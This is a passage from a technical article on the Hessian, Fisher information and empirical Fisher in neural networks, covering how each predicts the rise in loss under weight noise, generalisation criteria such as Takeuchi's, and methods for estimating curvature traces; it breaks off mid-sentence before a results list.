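Part of the excess in the first row comes from the slope. Kunstner and colleagues write F_emp as the covariance of the single-example gradients plus the outer product of the average gradient with itself. Here the gradients have variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the squared slope is 0.04, so F_emp is 0.25. Subtracting the squared slope would still leave 0.21, more than twice the curvature.

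The unlikely answer accounts for 0.081 of the 0.09 in F. For a confident model, the ratio of F_emp to F is therefore close to the unlikely answer's true frequency divided by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model assigns probability 0.99 to the likely answer and the true frequency is 0.98, F is 0.0099 and F_emp is 0.0197, twice as large. This model's loss is only 0.004 nats above the best possible, so a good held-out loss is weak evidence that F_emp is close to F.

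### Which condition fails

Kunstner and colleagues consider both conditions unlikely to hold in machine learning. A simple model usually can't reproduce the true probabilities. A large network may be flexible enough to do so, but it seldom has enough data for its size. It also fits the training labels so closely that its gradients, and therefore F_emp, shrink towards zero, while the Hessian generally doesn't. With fresh data, an experimenter can average over as many examples as needed, so only the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones remains.

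Martens gives a small counterexample. A model has one weight θ, which is also its prediction, and the single data point is 0. Under squared error the loss is ½θ², so H = F = 1 everywhere, but F_emp = θ². Noise of σ = 0.1 raises the expected loss by 0.005 at any θ. The increase predicted from F_emp is 0.00005 at θ = 0.1 and 0.045 at θ = 3.

If the model has the wrong form, F_emp can differ from the Hessian and the Fisher even with unlimited data. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, consider estimating a mean with a model that assumes a variance of 1. The Hessian and the Fisher are both 1, while F_emp converges to the variance of the data. If that variance is 4, F_emp is four times too large at the exact minimum with unlimited data. In a logistic regression experiment by Kunstner and colleagues, F_emp was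 a good approximation only on the dataset that satisfied the model's assumptions, where accuracy was 73 per cent. Accuracy was at least 85 per cent on the datasets that violated them.

Thomas and colleagues also bound the distances between H, F and F_emp by the χ² divergence between the data and the model, which is the sum over labels of (q − p)²/p. The matrices must converge as this divergence shrinks, but the divergence does not track the loss closely. If a label occurs 1 per cent of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.0001, the error raises the average loss by less than 0.04 nats but the χ² divergence by almost 1. In experiments on deep networks, they found the matrices "remarkably aligned, albeit with different scales", but a prediction of the loss under noise depends on the scale.

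### The residual term

Replacing H with F avoids the problem of observed labels but still drops R. A small change to the one-logit model shows the error this can cause. Suppose the logit is z = ½w², with w = 2.096 so that the model still predicts 0.9, and the true frequency is again 0.7. The first derivative of z with respect to w is 2.096 and the second is 1. F is now 0.09 × 2.096² = 0.40, and R is the error 0.2 times 1, so H = 0.60. F_emp is 1.10.

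| Source, at σ = 0.1 | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Predicted from H | 0.0030 |
| Predicted from F | 0.0020 |
| Predicted from F_emp | 0.0055 |
| Direct calculation | 0.0030 |

The missing 0.0010 arises because noise on w raises the average logit by ½σ² = 0.005. The logit depends on the square of w, so equal positive and negative steps in w change it by different amounts. The model already overestimates the frequency, so the loss increases with the logit, at a slope of 0.2, and the higher average logit adds 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 nats. If the model underestimated the frequency instead, R would be negative and F would overstate the rise.

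Dauphin and colleagues call R the "Nonlinear Modeling Error" matrix. Many papers drop it because it vanishes when a network fits every example perfectly. In Dauphin and colleagues' training experiments, described earlier, a penalty on tr(G) improved accuracy, but a penalty on tr(H) did little, as did ordinary weight noise, which acts on both tr(G) and tr(R). They estimated tr(G) by drawing a label from the network's own probabilities and squaring the length of the gradient for that label.

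The two penalties differ only by tr(R), so the residual can't have been negligible throughout training. But the experiment measured accuracy after training, so it doesn't show how large tr(R) is in a finished network.

The activation function strongly affects R. In a fully connected network, most terms in R contain the activation's second derivative, including all those within a single layer. For ReLU this derivative is zero except at the kink, where software also sets it to zero. Dauphin and colleagues replaced ReLU with a family of smooth functions that approach it. The closer the function came to ReLU, the more R concentrated in rare, very large entries at units close to switching. A computed ReLU Hessian omits these entries.

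Martens concludes that H and G coincide for ReLU networks wherever H exists. For a plain ReLU network, their traces are equal there, but the full matrices can differ. For example, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, with input 1 and target 0, has squared-error loss ½(uv)². At u = v = 1, both matrices have 1s on the diagonal, but the off-diagonal entries are 2 in H and 1 in G. The predicted rise in loss is the same from either matrix if the noise is independent. If both weights receive the same draw, it is 3σ² from H and 2σ² from G.

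### Fixed training labels

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, argue that the usual equality between Hessian and Fisher fails even for cross-entropy loss. Their "Fisher" is F_emp. Averaging the identity for −∇² log p over the observed labels gives

H = F_emp − average of ∇²p(y|x) / p(y|x)

and the last average vanishes if the model's probabilities equal those of the data. But each training example has one fixed label, so an exact match would require a probability of 1 for every observed label. Softmax reaches 1 only as the weights go to infinity, so no network with finite weights satisfies the condition.

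This argument rules out only an exact match on the training set, and predicting the effect of noise doesn't require one. On fresh text, a model that gives probability 0.7 to words that follow 70 per cent of the time adds no mismatch on average, even though each position has only one observed word.

Zhang, Yang and Tu trained image classifiers to 100 per cent training accuracy with cross-entropy and to more than 95 per cent with squared error. In a single fully connected layer, they compared the Hessian with the covariance of the gradients, which is nearly proportional to F_emp close to a minimum, along the Hessian's 1,000 steepest directions. The directions of the two matrices were nearly aligned, but the gradient variance grew as a power of the curvature, with exponents of up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy and close to 1 for squared error. At an exponent of 1.4, a direction with ten times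 the curvature has about 25 times the gradient variance. The exponent also varied between layers, so a single correction factor for the whole network would make some estimates too high and others too low.

They also point out that the Hessian has the units of the loss, while the gradient covariance has those units squared. Measuring the loss in bits instead of nats multiplies H by 1.44 and F_emp by 2.08. Even for a perfectly matched model, then, F_emp equals H only if the loss is in nats.

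### Where the empirical Fisher is useful

People keep using F_emp because it is convenient. Martens says it takes essentially no extra computation for anyone already computing the gradient. According to *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025), it is the most common variant in practice because it avoids sampling from the model. It has no negative eigenvalues, and with few examples it has low rank, which makes it easy to invert.

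Using F_emp instead of F saves less computation than it seems to. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation as F_emp. They suspect that people avoid this estimate more because of software libraries than because of computation. Like F_emp, F has no negative eigenvalues.

Some tasks need only a ranking of the weights or examples. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) uses the diagonal of F_emp to judge which weights a merge should change least, and notes that F_emp equals neither the Fisher nor the Hessian. Multiplying every entry by three would leave the ranking of the weights unchanged, but it would triple any rise in loss predicted from those entries.

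Most of the comparisons in language models come from work on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a trained model by combining gradients with the inverse of a curvature matrix. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, scored 500,000 sentences for their influence on agreement between determiners and nouns, once with observed next tokens in the curvature matrix and once with sampled ones. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.998 and shared 97 per cent of their 60,000 most influential sentences. This is reassuring about the order of influence, which is all the study relies on, but a rank correlation doesn't measure differences in scale.

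Recent papers disagree about which labels to use. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) chooses observed labels because influence functions start from the condition that the training loss has zero slope. But differentiating that condition gives the Hessian H, which F_emp matches only if the model fits the data's probabilities. Martens warns against confusing H with F_emp. Averaging second derivatives over the observed labels gives H, while averaging squared first derivatives over them gives F_emp. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), a paper on training methods, samples labels from the model to measure the geometry of the weights, because data labels would mix the model's training errors into the estimate.

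Dropping the residual term may matter less in influence functions. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that the full Hessian gave influence scores as good as those from G or slightly better, and that both did better than approximations to G that take less compute. This is indirect evidence about noise prediction, because influence functions use the inverse of the matrix and noise prediction uses the trace.

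A simple way to check F_emp on a particular language model is to compute the average squared length of the single-token gradients twice on the same text, once with the real next tokens and once with tokens drawn from the model. The ratio of the first average to the second is tr(F_emp)/tr(F), the factor by which using the real tokens instead of sampled ones changes the prediction for independent noise of equal size on every weight. A ratio near one doesn't show that R is small, because neither average includes R.

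The low rank of F_emp is also less of a problem for the trace than for the inverse. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) computed F_emp from 32 examples for a model with about 600 million weights. The matrix covered so few directions that applying its inverse hardly changed the direction of a test gradient. The trace from 32 random examples is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the full tr(F_emp).

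## Curvature on training data and on held-out data

The Hessian, F and F_emp are all averages over examples, so their values depend on which examples are used. The second-order formula predicts the change in the loss whose curvature is used. To predict a rise in held-out loss, an experimenter needs the trace of the Hessian on the held-out data or on fresh data of the same kind. The training Hessian predicts the rise in training loss, which can be far smaller.

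### How certainty flattens the training loss

A classifier trained on the same photographs for hundreds of epochs eventually gives nearly all its probability to the right label of each one. Suppose there are two labels and the network gives the right one probability 1 − e. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit then has size e, and the example adds e² to F_emp and e(1 − e) to G. The residual term also shrinks in proportion to e. When e falls from 0.1 to 0.001, F_emp falls by a factor of 10,000 and G by a factor of about 90.

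Some of this flattening comes from the scale of the logits alone. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1 lowers the training loss further. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* shows that, in a linear model, even a sharpness measure adjusted for the size of the weights approaches zero under this scaling. The same scaling can raise the loss on held-out photographs that the classifier gets wrong. If it assigns probability 0.999 to the wrong class, the loss is 6.9 nats, and doubling the logits raises it to 13.8.

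A two-label classifier with noise added only to its bias shows how far apart the matrices can get. The bias is a single weight that shifts the logit of every input by the same amount. The logit is linear in the bias, so H = G. The network gives the right label a probability of 0.999 on every training photograph. On 90 per cent of new photographs it also gives its preferred label a probability of 0.999, but some of these answers (2 per cent of all new photographs) are wrong. On the other 10 per cent it gives its preferred label a probability of 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time.

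| Photographs | Share of held-out set | Loss | G | F_emp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and right | 88% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Certain and wrong | 2% | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| Uncertain | 10% | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Held-out average | | 0.200 | 0.0219 | 0.0410 |
| Training average | | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |

Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to the bias raises the held-out loss by about 0.0027 nats. G computed on held-out data predicts an increase of 0.0027, and F_emp computed on the same data predicts 0.0051. When computed on training data, G predicts 0.00012, which is too low by a factor of 22, and F_emp is too low by a factor of about 20,000.

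The confident mistakes account for two thirds of the held-out loss and half of F_emp, but almost none of G. At a confident mistake the loss is nearly a straight line in the logit, rising by one nat for each unit the logit moves the wrong way, so the gradient is close to its maximum and the curvature is close to zero. If the new photographs were 98 per cent easy ones and 2 per cent confident mistakes, with no uncertain ones, G would be 0.001 and F_emp would be 0.020.

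In a deep network, the confident mistakes also contribute to the residual term, with an error close to 1. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, compared training and test Hessians for VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on several standard datasets and found that their spectra differed clearly in magnitude. For the network trained on handwritten digits, most of G's eigenvalues were much smaller than the residual term's on training images but comparable to them on test images. Papyan concluded that the residual is never negligible next to G. On test digits, however, the residual's positive and negative eigenvalues were nearly symmetric around zero, so they almost cancel in the trace. This fits the earlier point that the residual's diagonal is zero in ReLU networks. For independent noise of equal size on every weight, the prediction therefore depends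 almost entirely on the trace of G, which is smaller on training data than on test data.

Language models that see most of their text only once have less chance to open such a gap than image classifiers do.

### Unlabelled inputs and shifted data

Achille and colleagues point out that computing F requires no labels from the data. Anyone about to use a network on a new kind of input can therefore measure F before paying for labels.

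Suppose that users of the classifier above start sending blurred photographs, and the share of uncertain ones grows from 10 to 40 per cent. F, which equals G, increases from 0.022 to 0.085, and the predicted rise in loss from the same noise nearly quadruples, to 0.011 nats. Measuring F on a few thousand of the blurred photographs would reveal this change, but measuring it on the old ones would not.

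Labels can also shift while the inputs stay the same. F and the KL divergence caused by the noise then stay the same, but the change in loss may differ. In the earlier model, whose logit is ½w² and which gives yes a probability of 0.9, F is 0.40 whatever the true frequency of yes. If that frequency falls from 0.9 to 0.5, R rises from 0 to 0.4. Noise of σ = 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.0040 nats instead of 0.0020. The prediction from F is still 0.0020, while the prediction from F_emp is too high, at 0.0090. Detecting this kind of error requires labelled data from the new setting.

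On shifted data the gradient can be large, which makes the results vary more between random perturbations. Pairing each perturbation with its opposite therefore matters more.

### The Takeuchi information criterion

Kei Takeuchi's 1976 formula uses held-out curvature to estimate the generalisation gap, which is held-out loss minus training loss. His argument is consistent with the noise formula. It defines w* as the weights with the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, and assumes that training finds the exact minimum on N examples.

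The average gradient over unlimited data is zero at w*. The average gradient over the N training examples, g, is a random vector at w* with covariance C/N, where C is the covariance of single-example gradients and equals F_emp at w*. This gradient shifts the training minimum away from w* by about −H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian, so the shift has covariance of about H⁻¹CH⁻¹/N across training sets.

The choice of training set thus acts like correlated weight noise around w*. Putting its covariance into the earlier formula ½ tr(HΣ) gives an average rise in held-out loss of ½ tr(H⁻¹C)/N. The training loss is lower at its own minimum than at w* by the same amount, so

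gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹C)/N

If the model can reproduce the data's probabilities, C = H and the estimate becomes the number of weights divided by N, which is Akaike's information criterion. For a model with 500 weights and 5,000 examples, that is 0.1 nats. If the model has the wrong form, Takeuchi's and Akaike's criteria disagree. In the earlier example, the model estimates a mean assuming a variance of 1, but the data has a variance of 4, so H is 1 and C is 4. With 100 examples, Takeuchi's criterion gives the correct gap of 0.04 and Akaike's gives 0.01.

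With the gradient noise C fixed, lower curvature makes the estimated gap larger, because the training minimum shifts further in a flat direction. Estimating the size of the gap therefore requires both the curvature and the gradient noise.

Thomas and colleagues tested the criterion on networks small enough that the matrices could be computed exactly. They reduced images of digits, house numbers and everyday objects to 7 × 7 grey pixels and trained five architectures: logistic regression, two fully connected networks and two small convolutional ones. The three datasets and five architectures, with three learning rates, two batch sizes and five training-set sizes from 5,000 to 50,000, gave 450 combinations. Each run lasted 750,000 steps, with measurements every 75,000.

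Most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian are close to zero, which gives its inverse very large eigenvalues, so Thomas and colleagues dropped every Hessian eigenvalue below a thousandth of the largest. A lower cutoff sometimes made the estimates very noisy, and a higher one made them much too small.

They computed H and C on test data and plotted the criterion against the measured gap. The points fell close to a line. The trace of the test Hessian alone followed the gap much less closely, even though it was also computed on held-out data. They reported these results as plots, without correlation coefficients. In a second experiment, they trained networks with 8 to 100 hidden units on 2,000 house-number images, and then trained 70-unit networks with between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels randomised. The criterion matched the gap more closely than Akaike's criterion did.

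Two approximations replace H with F. The first, tr(F⁻¹C), was almost as accurate as the version with H. The second, the ratio tr(C)/tr(F) described earlier as a check on F_emp, worked best where the gap was large and overestimated the gap where it was small.

The criterion is useful for explaining the gap, but it doesn't remove the need for held-out data. The successful version used test labels to compute C, and anyone with test labels can measure the gap directly.

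Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime*, trained more than 5,000 networks of 12 architectures on four datasets. The NTK (neural tangent kernel) regime is the limit of very wide networks, whose outputs stay almost linear in the weights during training. In this regime the loss has a single minimum, as Takeuchi's derivation requires. They used having many more weights than examples as a rough sign of the regime, and in such networks the criterion correlated well with the generalization gap. Outside this regime the correlation disappeared, and in one small three-layer network, with the matrices computed exactly, it was negative. In the larger networks, none of the traces of H, F and C correlated with the gap on its own.

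Many of the networks that Thomas and colleagues trained had fewer weights than examples, so the two studies seem to conflict. A likely reason is that Thomas and colleagues pooled different datasets and training-set sizes, across which the gap varies widely, while Naganuma and colleagues calculated each correlation within one architecture and dataset. It is easier to rank networks whose gaps differ a hundredfold than networks that differ only in their training settings.

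Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022), in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, showed that replacing a training input with a test input has the same effect on the loss as a particular change to the weights of one layer. The gap between test and training loss then splits into contributions from each direction in weight space, and each contribution grows with the sharpness of the loss and the spread of the equivalent weight changes in that direction. The spread increases with the size of the weights, so two equally sharp networks can have different gaps.

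### Flat minima and generalisation

A much more famous claim is that flat minima generalise better. It compares the held-out losses of different networks, whereas the noise formula concerns the change in one network's loss. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued for the claim in 1997, defining a minimum as flat if the weights can move within a large connected region while the error barely changes. In such a region the weights need few digits, so the network has a short description, which they argued should make it overfit less. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), they also required the minimum to be equally flat for each weight. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Keskar and colleagues with influential evidence that training on large batches of examples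 tends to end in sharp minima and training on small batches in flatter ones.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) challenges the claim that flat minima generalize better. It uses the rescaling described earlier, which multiplies the first layer's weights in a ReLU network with one hidden layer by α and divides the second layer's by α without changing the outputs. Under the paper's reading of the 1997 definition, every minimum is infinitely flat, because the region of equal error extends without limit along this rescaling. The rescaling also divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α², so for every minimum with a nonzero Hessian there is another with the same held-out loss and arbitrarily large curvature.

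The noise prediction still holds after rescaling because the network's response to noise changes along with the curvature. If the trace is 1,000, with 600 from the first layer and 400 from the second, and σ = 0.01, the predicted rise in loss is 0.05 nats. Rescaling with α = 5 changes the trace to 600/25 + 400 × 25 = 10,024 and the predicted rise to 0.50 nats.

The actual rise in loss grows too. Adding δ₁ to the rescaled first layer and δ₂ to the rescaled second layer gives the same function as adding δ₁/5 and 5δ₂ to the original layers. Noise of 0.01 in the rescaled network therefore has the same effect as noise of 0.002 in the original's first layer and 0.05 in its second. This equivalence is exact for noise of any size, even where the quadratic expansion fails.

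Sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling were the natural response to Dinh and colleagues, but they have had mixed results. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* tested several, mostly using the largest rise in training loss within a small region around the weights. Among 56 vision transformers with ImageNet test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Among 50 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, although errors on one of the test sets ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. The paper also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on a smaller image dataset, keeping only those with at most 1 per cent training error. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among convolutional networks trained with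 the same data augmentation, but the correlation was weak or negative across the whole group.

Studies disagree on whether flatter solutions generalise better. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites evidence that relative flatness, a measure unaffected by rescaling, consistently predicts when networks begin to generalise after a long delay. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found a strong negative correlation between ordinary sharpness and the generalisation gap for the language model GPT-2 trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, meaning that sharper solutions tended to have smaller gaps. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, proved that flatness implies generalisation for some two-layer ReLU networks, but found others whose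 flattest solutions don't generalise.

Sharpness also depends on the dataset used to measure it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that the solutions reached with large datasets, which generalise best, probably look sharp on smaller datasets. Comparing the flatness of two networks means little unless both are measured on the same examples.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* offers a possible reconciliation. It paired four measures of sharpness with four of complexity, such as the length of the weight vector, and tested whether a network that was both flatter and simpler than another also had a smaller generalization gap. In one group of convolutional networks, using the Hessian's trace and the length of the weight vector, this prediction was wrong 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Replacing the trace with the measured rise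 in training loss under noise of 50 per cent of each weight cut the error rate to 3.4 per cent. The choice of sharpness measure mattered much less when the complexity measure was the size of the network's outputs, and in another group of networks no pair of measures did well. Noise that large may be far outside the range where the loss is approximately quadratic, so curvature may not predict a sharpness measure even if that measure tracks the gap.

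## Measuring curvature in large networks

Methods for measuring curvature in large networks compute only the property of the Hessian required for a prediction, usually its trace, and never the full matrix. They use ordinary passes through the network. A forward pass runs data through the network and computes the loss. A gradient pass adds a backward pass that computes the slope of the loss along every weight, and takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass alone.

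| Method | Needs | Gives | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-vector product | Labelled data and a direction v | The vector Hv | About two gradient passes |
| Random probes | Hessian-vector products | tr(H) | One product per probe |
| Paired weight noise | Labelled data | tr(H), averaged over the range of the noise | Two forward passes per pair |
| Fitted noise | Labelled data | Every diagonal entry of H | A short training run |
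| Sampled labels | Unlabelled data | tr(F) or the diagonal of F | One gradient per example |
| Lanczos quadrature | Hessian-vector products | Approximate spectrum of H | One product per step, plus storage |

### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is only as long as the list of weights. It is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

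Hv ≈ [gradient at w + εv − gradient at w − εv] / 2ε

In the turned bowl, increasing a by one unit while holding b fixed changes the slopes along a and b by 50.5 and 49.5, which form the first column of H. Automatic differentiation can also compute the product of H and a vector exactly by differentiating the gradient calculation, but this is awkward when a large model's weights are split across many processors.

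*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, by Granziol and Juarev, estimates Hessian-vector products from the difference between two gradients. Each processor shifts its own share of the weights, and the rest of the computation is two standard gradient passes. One product for a 32-billion-parameter model took 22 seconds on eight GPUs, compared with 90 seconds using an earlier tool.

The step size ε must be small enough that the curvature barely changes along the step, but large enough that rounding error doesn't swamp the difference between the two gradients. For a v of length one, Granziol and Juarev calculate that the best ε is between 0.001 and 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic and around 0.1 in the 16-bit format bf16. In practice, the usable range was lower, and on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, a clear spectrum appeared only for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and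 at 0.01, the result looked like the spectrum of a random matrix. A model with 1.4 billion weights gave consistent results over the same range.

The lower limit on ε probably comes from rounding in 32-bit numbers. Because v has length one, ε is the length of the whole step, and a step of 0.00001 spread over 160 million weights moves a typical weight by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.02 are about 19 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so most weights of that size would round back to their original values. At ε = 0.0001, a typical weight moves by about four times that spacing.

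### The trace from random probes

Let v be a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The average of vᵀHv is then tr(H), because the off-diagonal terms average to zero, as they did in the average rise in loss under noise. Hutchinson's estimator, which Michael Hutchinson published around 1990, approximates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over random samples of v. Each sample takes one Hessian-vector product and one dot product.

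Probes with entries of +1 or −1 are more accurate than Gaussian ones. The square of each entry is always 1, so the matrix's diagonal entries contribute the same amount to every estimate, and only its off-diagonal entries make the estimates vary. In the unturned bowl, every such probe gives exactly 101. In the turned bowl, a probe gives 200 if its two entries agree and 2 if they differ, so it takes many probes to get an average close to 101.

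The trace of the Hessian is usually much easier to estimate in large networks. With Gaussian probes, the relative scatter of the estimate is the same as the relative scatter between noise draws when the gradient term is absent. For the earlier mixed spectrum, the typical error is about 14 per cent with one probe and about 4.5 per cent when averaging ten. If the noise differs between weights, multiplying each entry of the probe by that weight's noise standard deviation makes the same method estimate Σᵢ sᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

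### The trace from the loss alone

Someone who can only evaluate the loss can still measure the trace. For one noise vector δ, added and then subtracted,

tr(H) ≈ [L(w + δ) + L(w − δ) − 2L(w)] / σ²

and averaging over several pairs reduces the scatter. This takes no gradients and no special software. It only counts as a prediction if σ is smaller than the noise of interest, since at the same σ the experimenter has simply measured the answer.

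Granziol and Juarev prove that a second difference of this kind equals a weighted average of the curvature along the line between the two perturbed points. The averaging weight is greatest in the middle and falls linearly to zero at the ends. Larger noise therefore averages the curvature over a longer line. For the earlier loss ½w² + 100w⁴, whose curvature at zero is 1, Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01 gives an estimate of 1.06 and σ = 0.1 gives 7.

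If the noise is very small, the rise in loss is hard to measure. With a trace of 1000 and σ = 0.001, the rise is 0.0005 nats. If the losses of single tokens are independent with a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the average over a million tokens has a sampling error of 0.0025 nats, five times the rise. Most of this error cancels if all three losses use the same tokens. Rounding error doesn't cancel this way, and it stays about the same size while the rise shrinks with σ², so a smaller σ requires more precise arithmetic.

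The same forward passes also give an estimate of the trace of the Fisher information F. The average KL divergence between the clean and noisy predictions is about ½σ² tr(F), so dividing it by ½σ² gives tr(F). Subtracting this from tr(H) leaves tr(R), the trace of the residual term, which is otherwise hard to isolate.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, adjust the noise until it settles at a size that reveals the curvature. They give each weight its own noise variance sᵢ² and minimise

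average loss under the noise − β Σᵢ log sᵢ²

The loss term reduces each variance, the logarithmic term increases it, and β sets the balance between them. In the quadratic approximation, the loss contributes ½sᵢ²Hᵢᵢ for weight i, so the minimum is at sᵢ² = 2β/Hᵢᵢ. The formula in the paper is β/Hᵢᵢ because its expansion omits the factor of one half. Combining that formula with the convention used here would halve the estimated trace. In the unturned bowl, β = 0.005 gives noise of 0.01 on the steep weight and 0.1 on the shallow one, the sizes that raised the loss equally in the earlier example.

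Achille and colleagues use this method for networks whose loss is so irregular that the gradient at a single point gives a noisy estimate. The fitted noise covers a neighbourhood whose size is controlled by β. Measuring curvature over a neighbourhood also suits predicting the effect of noise, provided the neighbourhood is about the right size. But the method requires a training run, and a weight with zero or negative curvature has no finite best variance in the quadratic approximation, so higher-order terms or an imposed limit must keep the variance finite.

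### The Fisher information from sampled labels

Drawing one label per input from the network's own prediction gives an unbiased estimate of F, and the average squared length of the resulting gradients estimates the trace of F. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) describes the exact alternative, which computes a gradient for every possible label and weights its contribution by the label's probability. This is feasible for ten labels but not for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

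*On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning* (Soen and Sun, 2021) compares two estimators of the Fisher information that are unbiased for smooth networks. Both draw labels from the model. One averages outer products of gradients, and the other averages negative second derivatives of the log-probability. The variance of each is inversely proportional to the number of samples N, so the typical error shrinks as 1/√N. Only the second-derivative estimate can have negative eigenvalues. It is also biased for ReLU networks, because the computed derivatives miss the kinks in the ReLU function.

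In the earlier one-logit model, a sampled squared gradient is 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.24, against an average of 0.09. Estimating that average with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 700 samples, and 1 per cent takes about 70,000. The second derivative is 0.09 whatever the label, so one sample gives it exactly.

In a deep classifier, the last layer's weights affect the logits linearly, so the second-derivative estimator of the Fisher information has zero variance there. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, observed this in a four-layer sigmoid network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient estimator was noisiest in the last layer but more accurate than the second-derivative estimator in the other three.

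They also split the variance into a part from the choice of inputs and a part from the sampled labels. Using more inputs shrinks both parts, but drawing more labels per input shrinks only the part from the labels. For a fixed number of gradients, sampling one label per input is therefore best.

Sun's method uses every possible label instead of sampling labels. For each input in a batch and each label, it multiplies the log-probability by the square root of the probability and by a random sign, then adds up the results. The squared length of this sum's gradient, divided by the number of inputs, is an unbiased estimate of the batch's average tr(F). This takes one backward pass for the whole batch. For any diagonal entry of F, the standard deviation of the estimate from one pass is at most 1.41 times the true value, and averaging over batches reduces it.

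Sun tested the method on six combinations of network and task, using 8,192 examples for each, and computed the true diagonal of F exactly for comparison. The method's average relative error per weight was between 11 and 22 per cent. Computing F_emp took about the same time, and its error ranged from 17 per cent to a factor of 57. Small and large entries count equally in these averages, so they don't measure the error in the trace, but they show how inaccurate estimates from observed labels can be.

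The trace of F also changes over training. Achille and colleagues tracked it in image classifiers and found that it rose sharply early on, then fell while accuracy kept slowly improving. According to the KL formula, weight noise of a fixed size would disturb the predictions most in the early phase.

### Squaring a batch gradient

Software for training networks normally returns one gradient for a whole batch of examples, already averaged. F_emp needs the squared gradient of each example, and squaring the average instead gives a different quantity. If C is the covariance of the single-example gradients and B is the batch size, then

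- the correct trace of F_emp is |g|² + tr(C),
- the squared length of the batch gradient is |g|² + tr(C)/B on average.

Averaging cancels the differences between examples, and those differences make up nearly all of F_emp when the average gradient g is small. Suppose tr(C) is 1000 and g has length 1, so that the correct trace is 1001:

| Batch size | Squared batch gradient | The same, multiplied by batch size |
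|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1001 | 1,001 |
| 128 | 8.8 | 1,128 |
| 1,024 | 2.0 | 2,024 |
| 8,192 | 1.1 | 9,192 |

At a batch size of 128, the predicted rise in loss would be 114 times too small. Multiplying the prediction by the batch size nearly corrects this at 128 but makes it nine times too large at 8,192, because this also multiplies |g|². *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) also finds that squared batch gradients become worse estimates of the Fisher as batches grow.

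The error is common. Van de Ven found it in two popular libraries for continual learning, which means training one network on a series of tasks without losing performance on the earlier ones. It affects elastic weight consolidation, a method that uses the diagonal of the Fisher to penalise changes to weights that mattered for old tasks. A tunable constant multiplies the penalty, and it had to be orders of magnitude larger when the Fisher was computed with batches of 128 than when it was computed exactly. The printed formula for the batched version sums the gradients in each batch, which would make the Fisher too large, but the larger constant suggests that the code averaged them.

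Once tuned, the batch version reached 83.4 per cent accuracy on a series of image tasks, about the same as ordinary F_emp at 83.3. The exact Fisher reached 84.9 per cent, and 84.6 when computed on only 500 examples per task. Tuning compensates for the error in scale, but a prediction of loss in nats has no constant to tune, so the whole error remains in the prediction.

The same caution applies to a shortcut in *Fishers for Free?* (2025), which reuses the running average of squared gradients that the optimiser Adam already keeps. Noise prediction needs a correction for the difference in scale, which the paper notes but says many applications don't need to correct. With Adam's usual setting, the average also covers roughly a thousand steps, so it includes gradients from older weights, and all the gradients come from training data.

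If labels are sampled from the network's own predicted probabilities, the expected gradient for each input is exactly zero. The |g|² term therefore disappears, and B times the squared length of the batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of tr(F) at any batch size. Each batch needs only one backward pass and no special software.

### Tokens and sequences

This error takes a second form in language models, because one sequence contains many predictions. The noise formula uses the average loss per token, so the matching F_emp averages the squared gradients of each token's loss. Scripts often compute one gradient per sequence instead.

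Suppose the squared gradient of a single token is 1000 on average, the sequences are 1,024 tokens long, and the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated with mean zero. The results for noise of σ = 0.001 are:

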